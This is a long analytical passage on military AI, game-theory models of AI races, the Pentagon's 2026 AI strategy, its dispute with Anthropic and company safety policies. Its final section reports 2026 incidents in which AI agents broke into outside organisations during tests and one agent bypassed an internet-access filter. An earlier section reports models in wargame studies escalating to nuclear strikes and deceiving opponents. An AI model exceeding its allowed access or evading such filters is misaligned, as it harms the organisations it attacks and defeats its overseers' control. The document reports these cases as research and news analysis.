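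The current system, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines drone video, satellite images, radar and other information on one map. It proposes possible targets, and officers can use it to pass an approved target to a unit that can attack it. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that the military had used computer vision to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. She said people checked the software's suggestions.

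Purchases of Maven grew as its task expanded. Palantir's contract for the system was worth up to $480 million in May 2024, and a year later the Pentagon raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion. NATO bought a version in 2025. In March 2026 Reuters reported that a Pentagon memo had made Maven a programme of record, which gives it a long-term place in the budget.

The army's results with Maven explain the demand for it. *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), by Emelia Probasco of CSET, reports that about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven in exercises, could match the output of a targeting cell that had needed some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An officer told Bloomberg that he could approve 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it.

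At 80 targets an hour, he would have 45 seconds for each, compared with two minutes at 30. The software may do the searching that used to take up most of the two minutes, so the faster pace is not necessarily careless, but it leaves less time to notice a mistake. According to Bloomberg, Maven correctly identified a tank about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow, compared with 84 per cent for people. Those figures are from 2024 or earlier, and the recognition software has probably improved since.

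Maven is good evidence for the critics' claim that a capability tends to spread beyond its first task. A system for sorting video became part of the process of choosing whom to attack within seven years and under two administrations. Maven is weaker evidence that the tool made war more harmful, because the Pentagon has not published data showing whether the strikes it supported hit more or fewer of the wrong people than strikes planned by the old method.

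### Language models in war games

Maven's first software recognised objects. Armed forces have since become interested in language models, which can summarise intelligence and suggest plans. Researchers have run several experiments to test what such models would recommend in a crisis.

Juan-Pablo Rivera, Gabriel Mukobi, Anka Reuel and colleagues ran the best-known early wargame between language models for *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). They invented eight countries and had a copy of the same model govern each one for 14 turns. On every turn, each copy chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, which began with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack, and ran each combination ten times.

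The researchers scored every action for escalation. A peaceful gesture counted −2, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violence 28 and a nuclear strike 60. All five models escalated to some degree, often suddenly. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, had the largest rise, and its average score in the peaceful situation went from about 10 to 26. The models tended to build up arms against one another, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to be helpful and avoid harm.

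These models are now several generations out of date, and the experiment had no human players for comparison. The results also depend on the scoring weights the researchers chose, which count a nuclear strike 15 times as much as posturing. And because one model played all eight countries, any bad tendency it had was also present in every rival.

Some of the researchers behind an earlier experiment without human players joined Max Lamparth and others on *Human vs. Machine* (2024), which compared language models with 214 national security experts in the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models agreed with the experts on the broad course to take but could be more aggressive in particular actions. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to its choices, so the models were not a reliable guide to how real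 people would behave.

A newer study, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), suggests that better models do not solve the problem. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of them. The models reasoned at length about their opponents' intentions and sometimes deceived them, so misunderstanding the game does not explain the escalation.

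Payne's high figure is partly due to the design of his experiment. Every game was already a nuclear crisis, and the available moves were arranged by degree of escalation, whereas Rivera and colleagues included scenarios that began without a crisis. A model may also treat a fictional war as a strategy game, in which bold moves have no real consequences. These experiments are therefore poor predictors of how often an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike. They are more useful as a warning against handing such decisions to a model because it is calm or clever. No government is known to have handed them over.

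### Computing power and harm

The leading public supercomputers are mostly not intended for harmful uses. El Capitan is an exception only if maintaining a nuclear deterrent counts as a harmful use, or to the extent that it helps produce weapons that would not otherwise exist. China's machines are harder to judge, because there is strong evidence that Chinese weapons designers use supercomputers but little evidence about how much they use the largest ones. By contrast, a large part of military AI budgets openly goes to finding and attacking people, though some of those attacks may be justified.

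Even a complete count of computing power would be a misleading measure of the military use of AI. A weapons laboratory needs months on an enormous machine to study a warhead, but once a company has trained an AI model, an army can run it on a tiny fraction of the hardware used to train it. Almost all of an AI cluster's computing could therefore serve civilians while the rest helped to choose thousands of targets.

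## Whether racing lowers care: the formal models

Opponents of racing say that developers take less care when they fear being overtaken. Researchers have tested the logic of this claim with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. A model can show the conditions under which competition would make developers careless, but only real-world evidence can show whether those conditions hold.

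### Trading safety for speed

In the best-known model, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's s is also the probability that its AI works safely. Otherwise there is a disaster that ruins everyone. Each team gets:

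- 1 if it wins safely
- 1 − e if a rival wins safely
- 0 if there is a disaster

The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out values above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. It would then win, and its average payoff would be about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its average payoff is s(1 − e). The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

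s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e.

Since s cannot be more than 1, the most safety the leader can afford is

s = min(1, Δ/e).

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader can set its safety level, s, as high as 0.2 and still win, so the risk of disaster is 80 per cent. With the same lead and enmity of 0.4, it can set s at 0.5, and the risk is 50 per cent. To overtake in this second example, the follower would have to cut its own safety to 0.3, for an average payoff of 0.3. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.3 (0.5 × 0.6), so the follower gains nothing by overtaking.

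The formula supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead gives time for care, but until the leader reaches complete safety, halving the enmity does as much good as doubling the lead. In this model, the leader's only reason to arrive early is to beat its rival, so it uses its whole lead for safety. A real company might use some of it to get to market sooner.

### More teams and more information

To see what happens on average, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and µ. When µ is high, capability matters much more than risk-taking. They compare teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. The table gives the results of their formulas for four cases.

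| µ | Enmity | Teams | Risk if teams know nobody's capability | Risk if they know only their own | Risk if they know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Extra teams usually raise the risk because they shrink the leader's lead. With n teams, the average gap between the best two is µ/(n + 1). At µ = 2, the gap averages 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five.

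Extra teams also raise the risk when nobody knows anything. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε, but this costs the team something only if it would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n. The gain and the cost balance when

s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

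At µ = 2 and e = 1, each team chooses complete safety in a two-team race but a safety level of only 0.4 in a five-team race. A team with many rivals will probably lose whatever it does, so it has less to lose by being careless.

Information raises the risk because the follower knows how much safety it has to give up to win, and the leader has to cut its own safety to make overtaking unattractive. Without that information, a team would give up safety for only a slightly better chance of winning.

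More information and more teams sometimes lower the risk. When enmity is 0.5 in the table, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own, because a leader can see when it is far enough ahead to take fewer risks. More teams can help if each knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks here and a weak team seldom beats four others.

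*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies a promise by companies to share very large profits, using the version of the model in which everyone's capability is known. In the model's terms, such a promise would lower e, because losers would still get something.

### When carelessness spreads

The teams in Armstrong's model work out their best choices in advance. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), developers instead copy whoever is doing well. A safe developer works at speed 1, while an unsafe one works at speed s but has a probability p of a setback in which it loses everything.

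Suppose the prize for finishing first is worth far more than anything developers earn along the way. The table gives the average payoff per round of the race, where one unit is what each of two safe developers gets when they share the prize.

| Developer | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 2s(1 − p) | s(1 − p) |

An unsafe developer beats a safe one and takes the whole prize, which accounts for the 2. It finishes s times sooner, so its payoff per round is s times higher, and it keeps the prize with probability 1 − p. Two unsafe developers share the prize.

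Everyone does better if all are safe than if all are unsafe when 1 > s(1 − p), or

p > 1 − 1/s.

Whether safe conduct spreads is a different question. If developers are equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival, safe ones do better on average when the top row of the table adds up to more than the bottom row. That means 1 > 3s(1 − p), or

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

Between these two limits, developers would all be better off if everyone were safe, but unsafe conduct spreads. If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the limits are a 33 per cent and a 78 per cent risk of a setback. At a 60 per cent risk, an unsafe developer gets 1.2 against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one. That totals 1.8, compared with 1 for a safe developer. Developers therefore copy the unsafe ones until all are unsafe and each gets 0.6, instead of the 1 each would get if all were safe.

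That case is a prisoner's dilemma, because a developer does better by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. At p = 0.7 the game is closer to the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. An unsafe developer would get only 0.9 against a safe rival, so no developer in a group of safe ones would gain by becoming unsafe. Unsafe conduct can still take over, because a safe developer gets nothing against an unsafe one.

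The zone grows with more competitors. Its lower limit remains 33 per cent, but five developers stay unsafe until the risk reaches 94 per cent. One unsafe developer is enough to beat all the safe ones, and a larger group is more likely to contain one.

### When regulation helps

Han and colleagues conclude that rules requiring safety help only in the middle zone, where the risk of a setback is between 33 and 78 per cent. Above that range, the risk is high enough that developers already choose to be safe. Below it, they are better off unsafe, because they would lose more from the delay a rule caused than they would gain from avoiding setbacks. In the example with a 60 per cent risk, a rule that everyone obeyed would raise each developer's payoff from 0.6 to 1.

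This conclusion depends on the model counting only the developers' payoffs and leaving out the public's losses. If each setback also caused the public a loss nine times as large as a developer's share of the prize, the lower limit would fall from 33 per cent to about 3 per cent, and regulation would be worthwhile in most of what Han and colleagues call the "innovation zone". They tested a version in which a setback also hurts the other developers, and found the same limits. That is unsurprising when the prize is near, because a safe developer that loses to an unsafe one has almost no payoff left for a setback to reduce.

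The lower limit also depends on how much developers value finishing sooner. If they cared only about the size of the prize, the time saved by being unsafe would be worth nothing to them, and they would all gain from safety at any risk above zero.

The upper limit may be too high, because the model gives a safe developer nothing even if its unsafe rival fails. If the safe developer could then finish the race and collect the prize, its payoff against an unsafe rival would be 2p, and the upper limit at s = 1.5 would fall from 78 per cent to about 54. A developer that expects its rival to fail has a reason to be patient, as long as the failure leaves something to win.

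When the prize is far away, the results change and can reverse, because developers care more about their income in each round. Han and colleagues give an example in which developers share a market worth 4 per round and safety costs each of them 1. Two safe developers get 1 each per round, and two unsafe ones get 2 each if they avoid a setback. If nobody checks for unsafe conduct, they all do better by being unsafe as long as the risk of a setback is below 50 per cent. But a developer that starts out safe and then copies its rival's last move does better than an unsafe one once the risk passes 25 per cent. Between 25 and 50 per cent, developers therefore tend to be safer than is good for their profits, and Han and colleagues say that policy should encourage risk-taking. The public's losses also matter, and counting them could easily change that advice.

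### Knowing what a rival can do

Researchers have since used other models to test whether Armstrong's warning about information holds more widely. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states competing to introduce a dangerous military technology. When states learn about their rivals, those that find they are far apart compete less, while those that find they are close have more reason to cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues also conclude that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. Armstrong's model is an extreme case of this, because the highest score wins however narrow the margin.

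Fudenberg and Koh (*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, 2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Armstrong about secrecy. In their model, two firms developing AI can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady pace. There is no danger while the more capable firm's AI stays within what safety research can handle, but beyond that point both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

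Suppose that profits grow by 20 per cent a year when both firms go at full speed, and that safety research advances half as fast as they do. Firms that start level with safety research do better by slowing to its pace if racing carries an effective risk of disaster above 0.2 × (1 − 0.5), or 10 per cent a year. Even then they may not slow down, because racing and slowing down are both stable over a middle range of risk, and firms will race if they expect each other to. Racing stops being stable only when the risk is high. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the firms care only about profit, so the result is more encouraging than one that relied on goodwill.

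Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. The disagreement with Armstrong comes mainly from whether teams choose once or keep adjusting. A follower that chooses only once can use information about its rival to decide how much safety to give up. If teams can keep adjusting, they can also use that information to respond when a rival speeds up, and the prospect of that response discourages cheating. AI companies release new models repeatedly, so the continuing game seems closer to their situation, except perhaps near the end of a race that one of them could win outright.

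### The number of rivals and the cost of disaster

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put more into speed and less into safety. If the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Mergers could therefore make AI safer in some circumstances, but would also concentrate power in fewer companies.

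Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it raises the risk of disaster on one side of the same critical number of firms and lowers it on the other. A government that subsidises computing power could therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how many firms are in it.

The cost of a disaster is the main variable in Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. Two states choose whether to race to superintelligence, with a 15 per cent risk of losing control if the winner raced, or to "pause", which carries no risk. If the winner takes everything, winning safely is worth 1, losing is worth 0 and a disaster is worth −C. Putting equally capable states and a fairly predictable race (an uncertainty of 0.1 in the model) into the formulas gives three results:

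- If C is below about 1.6, each state races whatever the other does.
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects the other to race.
- If C is above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

Doubling the uncertainty lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then gives a smaller advantage.

A gap between the states can lead only the weaker one to race. Suppose C is 2 and the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice. The leader then does better by pausing. But if the weaker state races while the leader pauses, its chance of winning rises from 12 to 38 per cent, which makes the risk worth taking. A lead therefore makes the leader more careful, as Aschenbrenner expects, but does not restrain its rival.

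Roussel and colleagues argue that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence, and they cite opinion polls, open letters and safety summits as signs that people increasingly fear losing control. We can't infer from these signs what value of C a government would use. In their model, one of the two states still wins under a "pause", but with perfect safety, so the pause isn't a complete stop. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe and has public support.

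Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, also ask when a state that is behind will use a risky technology. If the state is not very capable, or the rivalry is moderate, it waits until it has caught up with the leader. But a capable state that is behind a bitter enemy may use the technology before it catches up.

Other recent work makes the game longer or more detailed. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, allows for returns on investment before AGI arrives and for different beliefs about its cost and timing. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) treats the competition between the United States and China as a series of games, and suggests that accumulating shared risks could give them a reason to cooperate.

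### Experiments with people

People do not always play as the formal models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people recruited online played a race game in pairs. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and brought a larger immediate reward. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two shared them if they were level.

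Each unsafe choice raised a player's risk of losing everything, but this risk applied only to players who won or tied. A player who always chose the unsafe option faced the maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group, and one who chose it half the time faced half that risk.

The researchers had predicted that people would act more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but they found no difference. People's general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices either.

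The rules may explain part of the first result. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the other player is always safe. A player who is also always safe gets half the prize and nine points from the rounds, a total of 59. A player who is unsafe once finishes half a step ahead, wins the whole prize and ends with 110.4 points. Even when the maximum risk is 90 per cent, one unsafe round in nine carries a 10 per cent risk, so this player averages about 99 points. If the other player did not respond, a single unsafe step at the right moment was therefore very profitable in both groups.

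The researchers then looked for patterns they had not planned to test. Players were more likely to make an unsafe choice if their opponent had just made one. For a player who was level and had just played safe, the odds were about 1.8 times as high after an unsafe choice by the opponent as after a safe one. When both had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about a quarter lower for a player one step further ahead.

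The effect of falling behind is less certain than the paper's title suggests. It was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just been unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

A more serious problem for the debate about racing is that everyone in the experiment had a rival, so it cannot show whether people would have been more careful outside a race. A better test would give some players the same choice between safe and unsafe development, but with a prize that did not depend on beating anyone. The stakes were also small, and a setback hurt only the player who took the risk.

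Language models are poor substitutes for human players here, as in the war games. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven models play the same game, including versions with three to five players. The models followed very different strategies, and adding competitors had no consistent effect on how often they played unsafely. Some could recite the rules but lost track of the score or miscalculated the payoffs. Relabeling the possible moves could also change what the models did.

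Exercises with policymakers are more realistic than formal models but harder to interpret. RAND has run a series in which participants respond to a fictional AI crisis in a meeting led by a simulated national security adviser. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on one scenario, called "Two Moonshots". These exercises can reveal options that a model leaves out, but they do not measure how much care the participants would have taken without a rival.

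### What the models assume

In both the Armstrong and Han models, safety work slows a team down. This assumption is reasonable for a test that delays a release, but some safety work makes a product better. An AI system that reliably follows instructions is easier to sell, and a company that avoids a serious accident may avoid months of repairs and investigations. Competition would encourage safety work that helped a team to win.

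Both models also give the whole prize to whoever finishes first. Sharing it reduces the pressure to cut corners, as lower enmity (e) does in Armstrong's model. If the United States and China are competing for customers in many markets, a model with one decisive prize will exaggerate the danger. Such a model fits better if the first superintelligence would give its owner lasting power over everyone else.

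Armstrong's model may also overstate how much rivalry reduces safety. In the model, a team with no rivals would always choose complete safety, because it loses nothing by delaying. A real company without competitors could still neglect safety to save money or please impatient investors.

For the question of worse uses, the most important assumption in these models is that the AI's purpose is fixed. In Armstrong's model, a successful AI is worth 1 to its owner whether it designs medicines or weapons. The prize in the model by Han and colleagues doesn't distinguish between uses either. The models are about accidents and loss of control, so they cannot show that racing turns computing toward more harmful purposes.

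A model of purposes would have to let each state choose what its computers do. In a very simple version, a state uses a share m of its computing for weapons and the rest for civilian work, while its rival uses a share m′ for weapons. If weapons are valuable only when they give an advantage over the rival, the state's payoff could be

(1 − m) + k(m − m′),

where k is the value it puts on a military advantage. If k is above 1, each state does best by using all its computing for weapons, whatever the other does. Their advantages cancel out, and each ends up with 0 instead of the 1 it would have had from civilian work. Nobody has been careless, and every weapon may work perfectly.

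In this sketch, doubling both countries' computing power doubles all the payoffs but does not change the best choice, so faster machines alone would not push either country toward weapons. Racing would do so only if it raised k, for example by making each government more afraid of the other. To test this, researchers would need to know how governments divided their computing before and after they came to see a rival as a threat, and what else changed at the same time.

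The sketch favours critics of military computing because it treats weapons as worthless when both sides have the same amount. Supporters of deterrence would add the value of any wars those weapons prevented. A fuller version would also count harm to other countries. It would give each use of computing diminishing returns, so states would usually divide their computing between weapons and civilian work.

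## Whether racing lowers care: the record

To find out whether competition has made developers careless, we have to look at real decisions and the reasons for them. The best evidence is a record that links a decision about a particular precaution to a particular rival. Timing alone proves very little. An official's claim to have acted because of a rival is weaker evidence than such a record, because people who want to move fast anyway can use a rival as an excuse.

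In early 2025, while politicians were talking about beating China, the US government dismissed many of its AI specialists, including people who worked on safety. Rendall and colleagues link the dismissals to the Department of Government Efficiency, which targeted probationary employees across the government. These cuts would have affected AI safety staff even without a race.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces grades that the Future of Life Institute gave seven AI developers in summer 2025 for their preparations against extreme risks. Anthropic got the highest grade, a D, and the Chinese companies Zhipu and DeepSeek scored zero. This fits the prediction that developers who are behind take more risks. But all seven had rivals, so comparing them can't show whether a developer without rivals would have been more careful.

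### Spacecraft and nuclear tests

The space race includes a clear case of a government giving up safety equipment to beat a rival. In 1964 the Soviet Union wanted to put a crew of three into orbit before the United States flew astronauts in Gemini, its new two-seat spacecraft. The Soviet Union had no new spacecraft ready, so engineers fitted three seats into a version of Vostok, a capsule for one. To make room, they removed the ejection seat, and the crew flew without spacesuits. Voskhod 1 landed safely that October, but a leak in the cabin would probably have killed all three. The rivalry's effect on safety was unusually direct, because the capsule had no room for three people in spacesuits and the Soviet Union wanted a crew of three because of Gemini.

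Both sides in the race to the Moon also paused crewed flights after fatal accidents. In January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed three Apollo astronauts. In April the Soviet Union launched Soyuz 1 with Vladimir Komarov aboard, although its uncrewed test flights had gone badly, and it suspended crewed flights only after he died when the parachute failed. Neither country flew another crew until October 1968, even though both still hoped to reach the Moon first.

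Rivals kept some of their restraint in nuclear testing. In late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing without signing a treaty, and none of them resumed for almost three years. The Soviet Union began again on 1 September 1961, and within a week President Kennedy ordered American tests to resume. His order is good evidence that a rival's action can end a country's restraint.

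Two years later, the three governments signed a treaty against testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and none of them tested there again. They continued the arms race with underground tests, and the United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after the treaty. The treaty ended the form of testing that spread the most fallout, but governments can keep a precaution much more easily when it puts them at little disadvantage than when it might decide the competition. It also helped that atmospheric tests are hard to hide, so neither side had to trust the other.

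### The Pentagon's AI strategy

Pete Hegseth set out the AI strategy of the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, in a memo to senior officials on 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and told officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the memo as one of three coordinated memos intended to put AI and innovation on a wartime timetable.

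He probably meant alignment in the technical sense, of AI doing what people intend. But the sentence comes between remarks about adoption rates and deployment speed, so he may partly have meant agreement among the department's own offices. His instructions are easier to interpret:

- Suppliers should make it possible to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release, and this is to be a main criterion in future purchases.
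- A "Barrier Removal Board" is to meet monthly, with the power to waive any requirement that is not in law. The memo lists testing, evaluation and certification among the areas where officials should remove "blockers".
- Officials are to weigh risks as if the country were at war.
- Seven leading projects must report every month on how fast they are deploying AI. One of them covers software agents for everything from planning a campaign to carrying out an attack.

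There is a reasonable argument for some of this. A new model may be more reliable than the one it replaces, soldiers who try a tool may find faults that laboratory tests missed, and some paperwork does not make anyone safer. Hegseth did not abolish testing, but 30 days is a short time to test a new model for military use, and an official whose monthly report measures speed has a reason to cut tests short. The memo's other measures cover how much people use AI and how it affects missions, but none explicitly counts errors.

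The memo is strong evidence that the race was a stated reason for the decision, because the man who made the decision gave that reason in the memo that put it into effect. He names no country, though, only "adversaries" and "the enemy". He also had other motives, since he regarded many of the department's procedures as relics. He ordered obstacles removed, but the memo doesn't show that anyone skipped a test. To show that care fell, researchers would need to know which requirements the board waived and what went wrong afterwards.

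Speed may also weaken restraints that countries share. In a commentary for the National Defense University, Annett writes that the American emphasis on faster decisions tends to make alignment with multinational norms a lower priority. This is an analyst's judgement, and she does not tie it to a particular agreement that the United States abandoned.

### The dispute over permitted uses

Hegseth's memo dealt with purposes as well as tests. It said the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". It also ordered officials to put a clause allowing "any lawful use" into all contracts for AI services within 180 days (by 8 July 2026).

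The Pentagon had already asked Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for such terms. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* gives the company's account from a court petition. The military began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy for government customers, and in September it insisted on "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

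Anthropic had different reasons for those two limits. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. That objection is about care, and it could stop applying if models became more reliable. The objection to mass surveillance is about purpose, since a more reliable model would only make the surveillance more effective. Amodei accepted that the military, not a company, should make operational decisions, but said his exceptions concerned broad areas of use.

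In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label traditionally associated with foreign adversaries, and barred contractors from using its products in their work for the department. It issued two designations, each under a different law, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that in August a federal court in California struck down one designation as unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements. In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

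The judges in Washington did not rely on a race with China. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing work the Pentagon considered necessary. He had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but thought the law depended on what the company did, not why.

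The case was still open in late November. Anthropic had asked for a rehearing in October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, Morse judged from the court's record that the full court would probably rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

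The Pentagon did not have to wait for the legal dispute to end before replacing Anthropic's models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent 2026) describes a hurried switch to other suppliers' models. The Pentagon had several suppliers to choose from. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle 2026), based on contracts that Biddle's publication sued to obtain, shows that OpenAI, Google and xAI also have close ties to the military. Competition between companies therefore made it easier for the government to punish one that refused, much as it had when Google left Project Maven.

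Refusing was expensive but did not ruin Anthropic. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that the company estimated its exclusion had cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and that it raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November. A smaller company, or one that depended on military contracts, might have given in.

Rivalry between states only partly explains this dispute. Hegseth justified his whole strategy, including the clause on lawful use, by citing a race. But a government might want the same clause in peacetime because it thinks elected officials should decide how the army uses what it buys. The California ruling adds a third motive, anger at a critic. The Pentagon tried to remove limits on use during a race, and Anthropic says it gave up most of its own, but the record doesn't show that either would have acted differently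 without China.

### Tying a pause to a lead

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the clearest example of a company changing a safety commitment because of competitors. Earlier versions committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, makes the commitment to delay depend on the competition. It applies to "highly capable" models, which roughly means models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. There are two situations in which Anthropic promises to delay:

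- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can contain the risk. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

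Anthropic does not promise to delay if a competitor is close behind and careless. Armstrong's race model predicts the least safety in that situation, when the leader has little time to spare. Anthropic also warns in the policy that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in, so even its remaining promises depend on its own judgement.

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that stopping alone could make the world less safe. If it paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research. According to the policy, this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic therefore loosened a promise about the future when no pause was under way.

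In a post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons. It could not clearly tell whether its models had crossed the old danger thresholds. Politicians had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And some of the protections it expected to need, such as security against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to achieve. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* adds that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because the admission could trigger a pause.

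These reasons are plausible, but they also suit a company that wants to keep up with its competitors. Anthropic had always been free to revise its policy, and earlier versions said it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. Critics reply that readers understood the old promise to pause as unconditional. Removing it matters even if it was never legally binding, because outsiders can no longer hold Anthropic to it.

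The rivals in the policy are other AI developers, not states. Rivalry between states had an indirect effect, because the political emphasis on competitiveness made a law binding all developers at once less likely. The policy took effect just as the dispute with the Pentagon was reaching a crisis, but neither the policy nor the post connects the two, so on the public record the timing is a coincidence.

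Competition between companies can raise standards too. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy in 2023. The new policy keeps the existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons and requires a public report on risks every three to six months. According to Anthropic's log of later changes, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of those reports. Version 3.4, from July 2026, still included the appendix on competitors. By then, the company was more open about its risks but promised less about what it would do if they were too high.

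### The pauses of 2026

Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work amid intense competition. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

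Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests. The company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused work on its most capable models again in September, after an agent in training bypassed a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company said it would pause all other training and evaluation of these models, and any other use of them with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds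 that OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authority.

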